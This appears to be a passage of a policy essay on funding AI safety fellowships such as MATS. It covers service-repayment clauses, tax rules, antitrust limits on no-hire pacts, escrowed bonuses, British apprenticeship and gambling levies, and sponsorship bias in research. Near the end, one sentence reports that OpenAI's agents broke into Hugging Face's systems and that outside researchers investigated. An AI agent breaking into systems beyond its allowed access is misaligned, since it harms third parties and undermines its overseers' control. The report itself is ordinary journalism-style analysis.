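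The court allowed those costs to include training players who never became professionals. This could matter for an AI safety programme, where some trainees leave the field. If 80% of fellows did the intended work, producing one such researcher would cost $40,800 ÷ 0.8, or $51,000. An EU funder might be able to defend that figure if it could document the costs. But the ruling dealt with rules that bound a whole sport, so it only indirectly supports a private clause.

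### Tax on conditional support

A service obligation can also change how the US government taxes a fellow's support. Section 117 of the tax code lets students working towards a degree receive money for tuition tax-free. Section 117(c) removes that benefit from any part of the award that pays for teaching, research or other services the student must perform to receive it. The Supreme Court had already taken a similar view in *Bingler v. Johnson* (1969). The electrical company Westinghouse had paid engineers while they wrote their doctoral dissertations, and the engineers had agreed to return to work there afterwards. The court held that the payments were taxable because they were in exchange for services, including future ones.

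The government might treat work for an approved nonprofit in the same way, even though the donor would not be the employer. Clinicians in the National Health Service Corps serve at sites the government chooses, and Congress had to write an exception into section 117(c) to keep their tuition tax-free, but there is no such exception for AI safety.

MATS fellows are not working towards a degree from MATS, so their stipends are probably taxable already. A service obligation could also turn the stipend into wages. Social Security and Medicare taxes on $15,000 come to $2,295, which an employer and employee normally split. The donor, MATS or the nonprofit where the fellow later worked would also have to withhold income tax, and it isn't obvious which.

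Convertible grants create a different tax problem, because forgiven debt usually counts as taxable income for the borrower. If a fellow accepted $12,000 of computing as a personal loan and the funder forgave it after two years of service, the fellow might owe tax on money that paid only for research. Keeping computing out of the loan would avoid this, but the funder could then recover at most $15,000 instead of $27,000.

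If a private foundation supports fellows directly, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) must approve its selection procedures in advance, and the procedures must be objective and non-discriminatory. Otherwise the foundation owes a 20% tax on each grant, or $5,400 on a $27,000 grant. Good Ventures could generally avoid this requirement by giving money to MATS and letting MATS choose the fellows. If Good Ventures reserved the right to select particular people, the IRS could treat the grants to those fellows as coming from Good Ventures.

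### Agreements between labs not to hire

Labs could make repayment unnecessary by agreeing not to hire fellows for two years, but this would risk breaking antitrust law, because it would remove some of the main bidders for the fellows' work and could hold down their pay. US authorities treat an agreement between competitors not to hire as illegal in itself if it isn't part of a legitimate wider collaboration, and can prosecute it as a crime. In 2010 Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar settled a government case over agreements not to recruit each other's employees. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by workers.

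A good motive would probably not protect the labs from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that a professional society could not justify its ban on competitive bidding among engineers by arguing that the ban protected public safety. Labs would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement not to hire fellows as a way to preserve independent safety research. California law adds another risk, since section 16600 now covers contracts that the restrained person never signed.

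A lab acting alone could decide not to recruit from MATS, and it could probably promise to wait until the programme ended before hiring fellows its own staff were mentoring. That promise would be limited and would support a real collaboration, so a court would be more likely to weigh its benefits.

A hiring fee is less restrictive than a ban, but it may still be unenforceable if it is too broad. In *VL Systems v. Unisen* (2007), a California appeals court refused to enforce a charge on a client that had hired a consulting firm's employee, in part because the clause covered even employees who had never worked for that client. A fee limited to recent fellows whom the lab had met through MATS would be easier to defend. Each lab should negotiate its fee separately, since a common price could look like an agreement to make fellows more expensive to hire.

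### Paying later, escrow and reputation

A funder that doesn't want to sue can hold back money until the fellow has done the work. It could pay the usual stipend, then a further $27,000 in eight quarterly payments of $3,375 during two years of independent work. A fellow who left early would lose $13,500 for each year not served, the same financial incentive to stay as a proportional clawback of $27,000.

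Paying the whole bonus at the end would strengthen the incentive to stay as the date approached. A fellow who left after 18 months, six months early, would give up $27,000, equivalent to $54,000 a year. But if a lab paid $200,000 a year more than the nonprofit, waiting for the bonus would make financial sense only in about the last seven weeks.

The drawback is that the bonuses would cost about $2.4 million if 88 fellows found independent jobs and stayed for two years, as in the middle estimate of available posts. Much of that money would go to fellows who would have done so anyway. The same sum would pay for 58 more fellows at Kidd's figure for the cost per fellow.

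Fellows might also doubt that a donor would still pay in two years. Putting the bonus in escrow would reassure them. The donor would deposit the money with a trustee at the start, and the trustee would release it only after checking that the fellow had done qualifying work. Any unclaimed money would go towards training someone else. The deposit should come from the donor, because a fellow who could lose their own deposit by leaving a named nonprofit would again be bound by a stay-or-pay clause.

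Reputational pressure costs less to apply, and Singapore has used it alongside financial penalties. Its government pays for promising students to attend university, often abroad, in return for several years of public service. Those who break this bond by leaving early must repay the cost with interest. In 1998 the Economic Development Board, then under Philip Yeo, began to publish the names of scholars who had done so. Critics said that someone who paid the agreed sum had honoured the contract. Yeo and other supporters saw the bond as a moral commitment that repayment could not fulfil.

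Singapore could shame scholars who broke a promise to serve their government. An AI safety funder would have much less power to do this, because many people in the field admire colleagues who join Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Publishing names could also expose the funder to privacy complaints in Europe, and to a defamation claim if it wrongly accused someone of breaking a promise. The funder could instead quietly refuse future grants to fellows who had broken their promise. Coefficient Giving funds so much of the field that its refusal could hurt, but mostly for people who wanted to leave a lab and return to independent research.

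## Whether levies add training, and what lab money does to independence

A government that taxed labs to pay for safety training would not have to sue fellows or defend a repayment clause in court. But the tax would be worthwhile only if it paid for training that nobody would otherwise have provided, and if the programmes stayed free to criticise the labs. Britain has recent experience of both problems through its taxes on large employers, which fund apprenticeships, and on gambling companies, which fund research, prevention and treatment.

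### The apprenticeship levy

Since April 2017, British employers have paid a levy of 0.5% on their annual pay bill above £3 million, according to Amin-Smith, Cribb and Sibieta's *Reforms to apprenticeship funding in England*. A company with a pay bill of £10 million owes £35,000. In England, the government credits these payments to an online account, which the employer can use to train its own apprentices. Smaller employers pay no levy, but the government also subsidises their apprentices. About 70% of England's £2.5 billion apprenticeship budget for 2023–24 went to employers that paid the levy, according to the Department for Education's *The Growth and Skills Levy*.

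The number of new apprentices fell sharply after the levy began. Holliday (2026), in *The impact of policy changes on apprenticeship starts since 2006*, counts 495,020 in the academic year 2016/17 and 375,910 in 2017/18, a drop of 24%. By 2022/23 the figure was about 337,000. EDSK, an education think tank, found a steeper fall, from 564,800 in the 12 months before the levy to 364,000 in the 12 months after. Holliday's 2016/17 total is lower than EDSK's pre-levy figure partly because that academic year includes the levy's first few months.

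The number of new apprentices fell most among young people. Between 2015/16 and 2022/23, it fell by 41% among under-19s and by 36% among people aged 19 to 24, according to FM Business Daily's *New research highlights need to reclaim apprenticeships for young people* (2024). The share of apprenticeships at Level 2, the most basic kind, also fell by about 15 percentage points. The number of higher-level apprenticeships almost tripled after 2016, and the average apprenticeship became 22% longer, according to the IFS's *Investment in training and skills* (2023). Part of the fall in numbers therefore reflects a move to fewer but longer courses.

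Other policy changes also contributed. The government was replacing the old apprenticeship courses with more demanding ones, and it had stopped paying training providers more for teenagers than for adults. The Resolution Foundation's *Trading up or trading off* found little evidence that the levy caused the fall at lower levels, but some evidence that it encouraged the growth at higher levels, where levy-paying employers were more likely to invest.

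Many of these higher-level apprentices were not new recruits. In a government survey published in 2017, 83% of those aged 25 and over said they had worked for the same firm before starting. That survey came too early to measure the levy's effect, but Holliday estimates that existing staff made up 94% of people starting management apprenticeships in 2022/23. Holliday compared starts with advertised vacancies, so the estimate would be too high if employers recruited some apprentices from outside without advertising. Most of the 17 people Holliday interviewed, who had worked for employers, colleges, training companies and government, thought the levy had shifted training towards existing staff because companies wanted to spend the money in their accounts.

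FM Business Daily reports that 54% of organisations paying the levy said they had converted training they already did into apprenticeships to claim back their money. This is a share of organisations, not of spending, so it doesn't show how much of the levy paid for training that would have happened anyway. Even so, it is hard to argue that the levy increased training overall, because the CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, concluded that employers' investment in training had continued to fall.

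Between 2017 and 2023, the levy raised £580 million more than the government allocated to skills and training across the UK, according to the IFS. A levy on labs could also end up funding other things unless the law reserved the proceeds for fellowships.

### The rules in force now

The government has since turned the apprenticeship levy into the Growth and Skills Levy. The rate and threshold are the same, but since 1 August 2026 employers have had less time and less public money to spend.

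| | Before 1 August 2026 | Since 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government top-up to each account | 10% | None |
| Time before unspent money expires | 24 months | 12 months for new money |
| Employer's share of costs once its account is empty, apprentices under 25 | 5% | Nothing |
| Employer's share of costs once its account is empty, older apprentices | 5% | 25% |

Other changes favour younger people. Since January 2026 the government has funded new level 7 (master's-level) apprenticeships only for people aged 16 to 21, or up to 25 for some disadvantaged groups. In September it stopped funding new places on three management apprenticeships because employers used them mainly to develop staff aged 25 and over.

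But employers can now spend levy money on "apprenticeship units", courses of 30 to 140 hours for people who already have jobs. The subjects include welding and how to introduce AI into a business. These courses may be useful, but large companies often pay for this sort of training without levy money. Companies also have only 12 months to use new levy money, which gives them more reason to spend it on whatever training they can arrange quickly.

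### How to tell whether a levy adds anything

Deadweight raises the price of each new place. If training one person costs C, and a share d of the levy pays for training that would have happened anyway, each additional trainee costs

C/(1 − d)

Kidd puts the cost of one more MATS fellow at $40,800. At that cost, a levy would spend $81,600 for each fellow it added if deadweight were 50%, and $163,200 if it were 75%.

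Evaluators have to estimate d differently for each kind of levy. Where companies spend the money on their own staff, as in England, evaluators can compare companies just above the levy threshold with those just below it, or ask employers what they would have done without the levy. Employers who fear losing the subsidy have a reason to understate deadweight, so the 54% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

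Australia's Training Guarantee, which began in 1990 and was suspended in 1994, instead required employers with payrolls above A$200,000 to spend at least 1% of payroll on structured training or pay the shortfall to the tax office. The minimum rose to 1.5% in 1992. But Australian employers were already spending an average of about 2.2% of wages on such training in 1989, and the scheme gave only companies below the minimum a reason to train more. Average spending rose to 2.9% by 1993 and fell to 2.5% by 1996, which is consistent with the scheme having increased training. However, a recession and recovery in the same years make it difficult to credit the scheme with the whole rise, and companies that had to document their training may have counted more of it.

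Targets can also reward training providers for relabelling courses. In 2010 the British government ended Train to Gain, which paid for qualifications for people already in work. Holliday's interviewees said training companies then rebadged many of the courses as apprenticeships, encouraged by officials whose main target was the number of apprentices. The number of apprentices rose from 279,750 to 457,280 in a year. Some courses lasted six months, so a company could run four in the time a two-year apprenticeship took. A board that judged AI safety programmes by the number of fellows could end up paying for many short courses and few long extensions, although fellows spend most of their time at MATS in the extension.

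If a levy went into a common fund for outside fellowships, labs would have nothing to claim back, and any deadweight would come from donors cutting their own grants. If the fund gave MATS $20 million and Coefficient Giving cut its grants to MATS by the same amount, MATS would train no more fellows. The levy would still shift the cost from donors to labs, which would satisfy anyone who objects mainly to labs getting free training. To find out whether the levy had increased training, an evaluator would need to track the total number of fellows and all the money reaching the field, including what donors did with the money they saved.

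### Who would really pay

A lab could cover a levy by paying staff less, charging customers more, or accepting lower profits. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the British government's economic forecasts, expected employers to pass most of the apprenticeship levy on to workers through lower wages. That would be harder for a lab, because it competes for researchers with companies abroad and with firms too small to owe the levy.

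Suppose a lab with 5,000 employees owed $20 million a year and recovered it all from their pay. The average employee would lose $4,000 a year, or 1% of a $400,000 salary. If a lab instead raised its prices to cover a levy of 0.1% of revenue, a $20 monthly subscription would cost two cents more. Neither change is likely to affect where researchers work or which model people use.

The total bill would also be small. MATS trained about a third of the people in Clay's dataset of nine fellowships and received $20.9 million in cash for 2025. If the other programmes cost about as much per person, training would cost the field around $60 million a year. Coefficient Giving's talent team spent more than $150 million in 2025, but that paid for much besides fellowships. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, or about $60 million every hour and a half and $150 million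 in less than four hours.

A flat $60 million fee would be unfair to smaller labs, because it would take 12% of revenue from a company at the $500 million threshold where New York's main duties begin. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would charge that company $250,000 and Alphabet $175 million. But Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and could reasonably object to a levy on all its revenue. If lawmakers taxed only AI revenue, Alphabet would have to decide how much of its search income depended on AI, and it would have an incentive to give a low figure.

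### Why Britain stopped relying on gambling companies' donations

Britain's regulator used to require gambling companies to give money each year for research, prevention or treatment, but it could not set the amount. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) explains that many companies did not pay their fair share, and that people thought the industry influenced where the money went. Much of the money went through GambleAware, a charity that commissioned services and research.

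Bowden-Jones, Hook and colleagues (2022), in *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom*, wrote that many universities, researchers and clinicians could not accept gambling industry money because of conflicts of interest or their institutions' rules. They proposed a compulsory levy of 1%, with an independent body such as the Medical Research Council controlling the research money. Others in the field thought that openness and good governance could make industry money acceptable.

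Critics also thought the donations had influenced which questions researchers studied. In Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* (2025), the campaigner Will Prochaska argued that the industry had always been comfortable with research on why certain individuals become addicted, but less comfortable with research on its products and advertising. An honest study of gamblers' personalities can still draw attention away from how a company designs its games.

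The compulsory levy began in April 2025. Companies pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, which is customers' stakes minus their winnings. Online operators pay the highest rate. The Gambling Commission collects the money by 1 October each year, based on the previous year's yield. According to the government's guide *Statutory gambling levy*, half goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. In England, the National Health Service commissions the treatment and the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) handles prevention. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, awards most of the research share, and the Gambling Commission directs a small part.

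The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the £90 million to £100 million the government had expected. But it replaced a lot of voluntary money. GambleAware's income was £86.5 million in 2023/24, including payments from companies that had broken the rules, and fell to £29.7 million the next year as donations dwindled, according to SBC News' *OHID reveals first recipients of £25m gambling harm prevention grants* (2026). The levy therefore raised only about £33 million more than GambleAware alone had received two years earlier, and its main effect so far has been to change who controls the money.

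### Complaints about the new system

UKRI's first large call for proposals drew criticism within weeks. It offered £10 million for a research centre and required applicants to form partnerships outside universities, which could include "industry". UKRI revised the details seven times. It told Times Higher Education that it did not require researchers to work with gambling companies, and would allow this only for a limited time and when the research was impossible otherwise. UKRI also bars companies that pay the levy from receiving the research money. Prochaska welcomed the clarification but still worried about partners that gambling companies had funded.

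Some academics wanted researchers who had accepted GambleAware's money excluded from the new grants for at least three years. John McAlaney, a psychologist who studies online gambling, replied that he could hardly think of a gambling researcher who had never received any. A ban on everyone with ties to the labs would cause the same problem in AI safety, where lab employees mentor many of the fellows.

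OHID set stricter terms for the charities it funds. Its *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026) required applicants to promise to take no direct gambling industry money after 1 April 2026 and to review any materials they had developed with industry or GambleAware funding. OHID provisionally awarded £25.4 million over two years to 33 organisations. About 39% of that was for GamCare, YGAM and Betknowmore, which GambleAware had also funded.

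*The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion piece in LabourList, complained that officials had rejected newer, independent charities while approving older ones that had built up reserves from years of industry money. But the established charities may have had better records and stronger applications. OHID also added seven groups in November, bringing the total to 40 (Tupikova, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*, 2026). One was Gambling with Lives, a charity founded by bereaved families and a prominent critic of the industry.

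The changeover was rough. GambleAware closed on 31 March 2026, a week before OHID published its first awards, which still depended on final agreements. Some organisations that had relied on GambleAware got nothing. The government hurriedly set up a temporary fund for charities shortly before GambleAware closed, according to Civil Society's *Short-term fund 'rapidly' set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026). An AI safety levy could do similar damage if donors withdrew when the law passed and the first grants arrived a year later. A fellowship that lost its staff and mentors during that year might not recover.

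It is too early to judge whether levy-funded research is better or more critical of the industry. UKRI has a research budget averaging £20 million a year from 2025 to 2030, and its new evidence centre opened only in May 2026. The government plans to review the whole levy by 2030.

### How sponsors affect research

The most careful evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. Drug companies often test their most promising products, so their trials could look better even if sponsorship had no effect on the results. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same combination of drugs but had different sponsors. All the trials were randomised, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug.

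For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Oostrom found little sign that sponsors had rigged doses, trial lengths or patient groups. Most of the difference arose because sponsored trials were more likely to be published when they favoured the sponsor's drug. The effect was smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

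Labs that pay for studies of their own models could create the same bias without anyone falsifying a result. Suppose a lab funds ten tests of a system for catching misbehaving models. The system passes six and fails four, but only five of the passes and one of the failures are published. Readers would see a success rate of 83% instead of 60%. Registering tests in advance and letting researchers publish without the lab's permission would solve much of this problem. A training grant that pays stipends instead of funding particular studies carries less of this risk.

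Mixing industry money with other funding may not protect independence much. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of heavily cited trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The trials tested different drugs, so the gap may reflect which treatments companies chose to test alone.

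The bigger risk for a fellowship is that lab money might influence what people learn to study. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals. For 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from one of them or collaborated with its staff. Only 20% of the papers disclosed such a tie anywhere in the text. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work.

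Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not show that the companies caused this pattern, since academics who already studied users may have sought out partners with data about them. In AI safety, labs might similarly be more willing to pay for fellows to study how to monitor a model than to fund work on whether governments should stop them from building it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) also found that industry-funded AI papers were becoming more common and more influential, and that their citations were more insular than those of other papers.

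A levy would not remove all of this influence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data researchers need as well as much of the funding. A fellow on a levy-funded stipend might still need a lab's permission to study its best model. Lawmakers who wanted independent research would therefore have to secure both money and access to models.

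### Donors whose fortunes depend on the labs

Lab wealth already reaches AI safety through donors. Jaan Tallinn, who contributed to the AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in the same round. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

Much more money may follow if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have combined charitable assets of about $370 billion. Giving away 10% a year would come to $37 billion annually. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects a similar sum,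 about $40 billion, and TNW describes his organisation as the largest expected beneficiary. Coefficient Giving is on course to give away $2 billion in 2026, half of it for global health.

These gifts would work somewhat like a levy. As a lab became more valuable, more money would flow to outside causes, and the company would not have to approve each grant. Only 0.16% of $37 billion would cover the estimated $60 million for AI safety training. If this money arrives, donors could say that lab profits are already paying for the training, although the money would come from shareholders rather than the companies.

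Most importantly, donors would have more control over the money than a levy board, which would have to follow the law. They can choose their causes, change their minds and give nothing to organisations they dislike. Some would also be funding criticism of companies in which they still held shares. A founder might sincerely want outsiders to find dangerous flaws in Anthropic's models, but a report that delayed a release could cost that founder far more than the grant. Donors could reduce this conflict of interest by first selling their shares, or by giving them to a foundation whose trustees had no ties to the company.

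Coefficient Giving offers some of this separation. Berger said "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and most of the roughly $7 billion it has directed since 2014 came from the Facebook fortune. It gave $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, investigating how the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If Anthropic employees replaced the Facebook fortune as Coefficient Giving's main source of money, grantees might wonder whether it would still pay for that kind of investigation at Anthropic.

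Another weakness is that funding from lab shares would shrink if share prices fell. If the shares lost half their value, $37 billion a year would become $18.5 billion, still about 300 times the cost of training the field. But an individual programme could lose much of its budget. Suppose a foundation held $100 million in lab shares and spent 10% of their value each year on a fellowship. A 60% fall would cut the fellowship's budget from $10 million to $4 million, or from 245 places to 98 at Kidd's figure. TNW argues that money for checking AI companies would shrink just when the case for checking them grew stronger. That depends on why the shares fell. A serious accident would increase the need for checks, but if customers had lost interest in AI, labs might build powerful systems more slowly. A levy on revenue would probably be steadier, because a company's share price can halve while its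 sales keep growing.

### Which safeguards would help

Pooling money from several labs makes it harder for any one of them to punish a programme by withdrawing its funding. But GambleAware also drew money from many companies and was separate from all of them, and researchers still distrusted it because its survival depended on the industry. Labs compete, but they could all dislike research that supported stricter regulation.

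Independent allocation addresses the choice of research more directly. Labs would pay into a fund and have no vote on its grants, much as OpenAI had no say over which projects its gift to the Alignment Project supported. The people choosing the grants would still need a rule about their own ties to labs. In the social media research, 34% of the academic editors Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined had worked with, or taken money from, one of the companies. A workable rule would let people with lab experience advise but not vote on work about a former employer, and would require everyone's ties to be published.

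Neither arrangement helps if labs can stop paying whenever they like. A lab could sign a binding contract to pay $1 million a year for five years, or put $5 million in escrow at the start. Programmes could then publish unwelcome findings in the second year without risking the money for the third. They would still feel some pressure in the fifth year, when they hoped for a renewal, unless different labs' contracts ended at different times. Fixed payments would also protect fellowships from a fall in share prices, provided the donor set the amount in dollars and put aside cash to cover it.

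A cap on each lab's share of the budget limits the damage if a lab withdraws. A programme with a $20 million budget that takes no more than 10% from any one lab would lose at most $2 million, or about 49 places, if that lab left. With a 50% cap, it could lose about 245 places. But five labs that each gave 10% would together provide half the budget, so the programme would also need a limit on total lab funding. Caps on funding also don't cover help in kind. MATS could replace donated computing credits more easily than its lab mentors.

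If labs pay voluntarily, multi-year contracts and independent allocation would do the most to protect programmes' independence, with caps as a backup. A levy would provide similar protection to the contracts and independent allocation, because labs could not withdraw and a public body would choose the recipients. But it would also risk political interference, which matters if a programme trains people to criticise the government's own AI policy.

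### What refusing lab money would cost

Programmes could instead refuse all money from labs. That may be the right choice for organisations that investigate labs or advise governments on regulating them, since even a suspicion of influence could make their findings useless. But if fellowships do the same, donors keep paying to train the labs' future employees, and the richest companies involved contribute only their staff's time.

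Refusing lab money also protects independence less than it seems to when a lab employee already sets the fellow's project. MATS's places with lab mentors cost roughly $2.7 million a year. If three labs split that equally, each would pay about $900,000, a little over 4% of the cash MATS received for 2025. Donors could then spend the $2.7 million on 66 more places with mentors outside the labs, or give it to organisations like Redwood Research that have to be able to criticise the labs.
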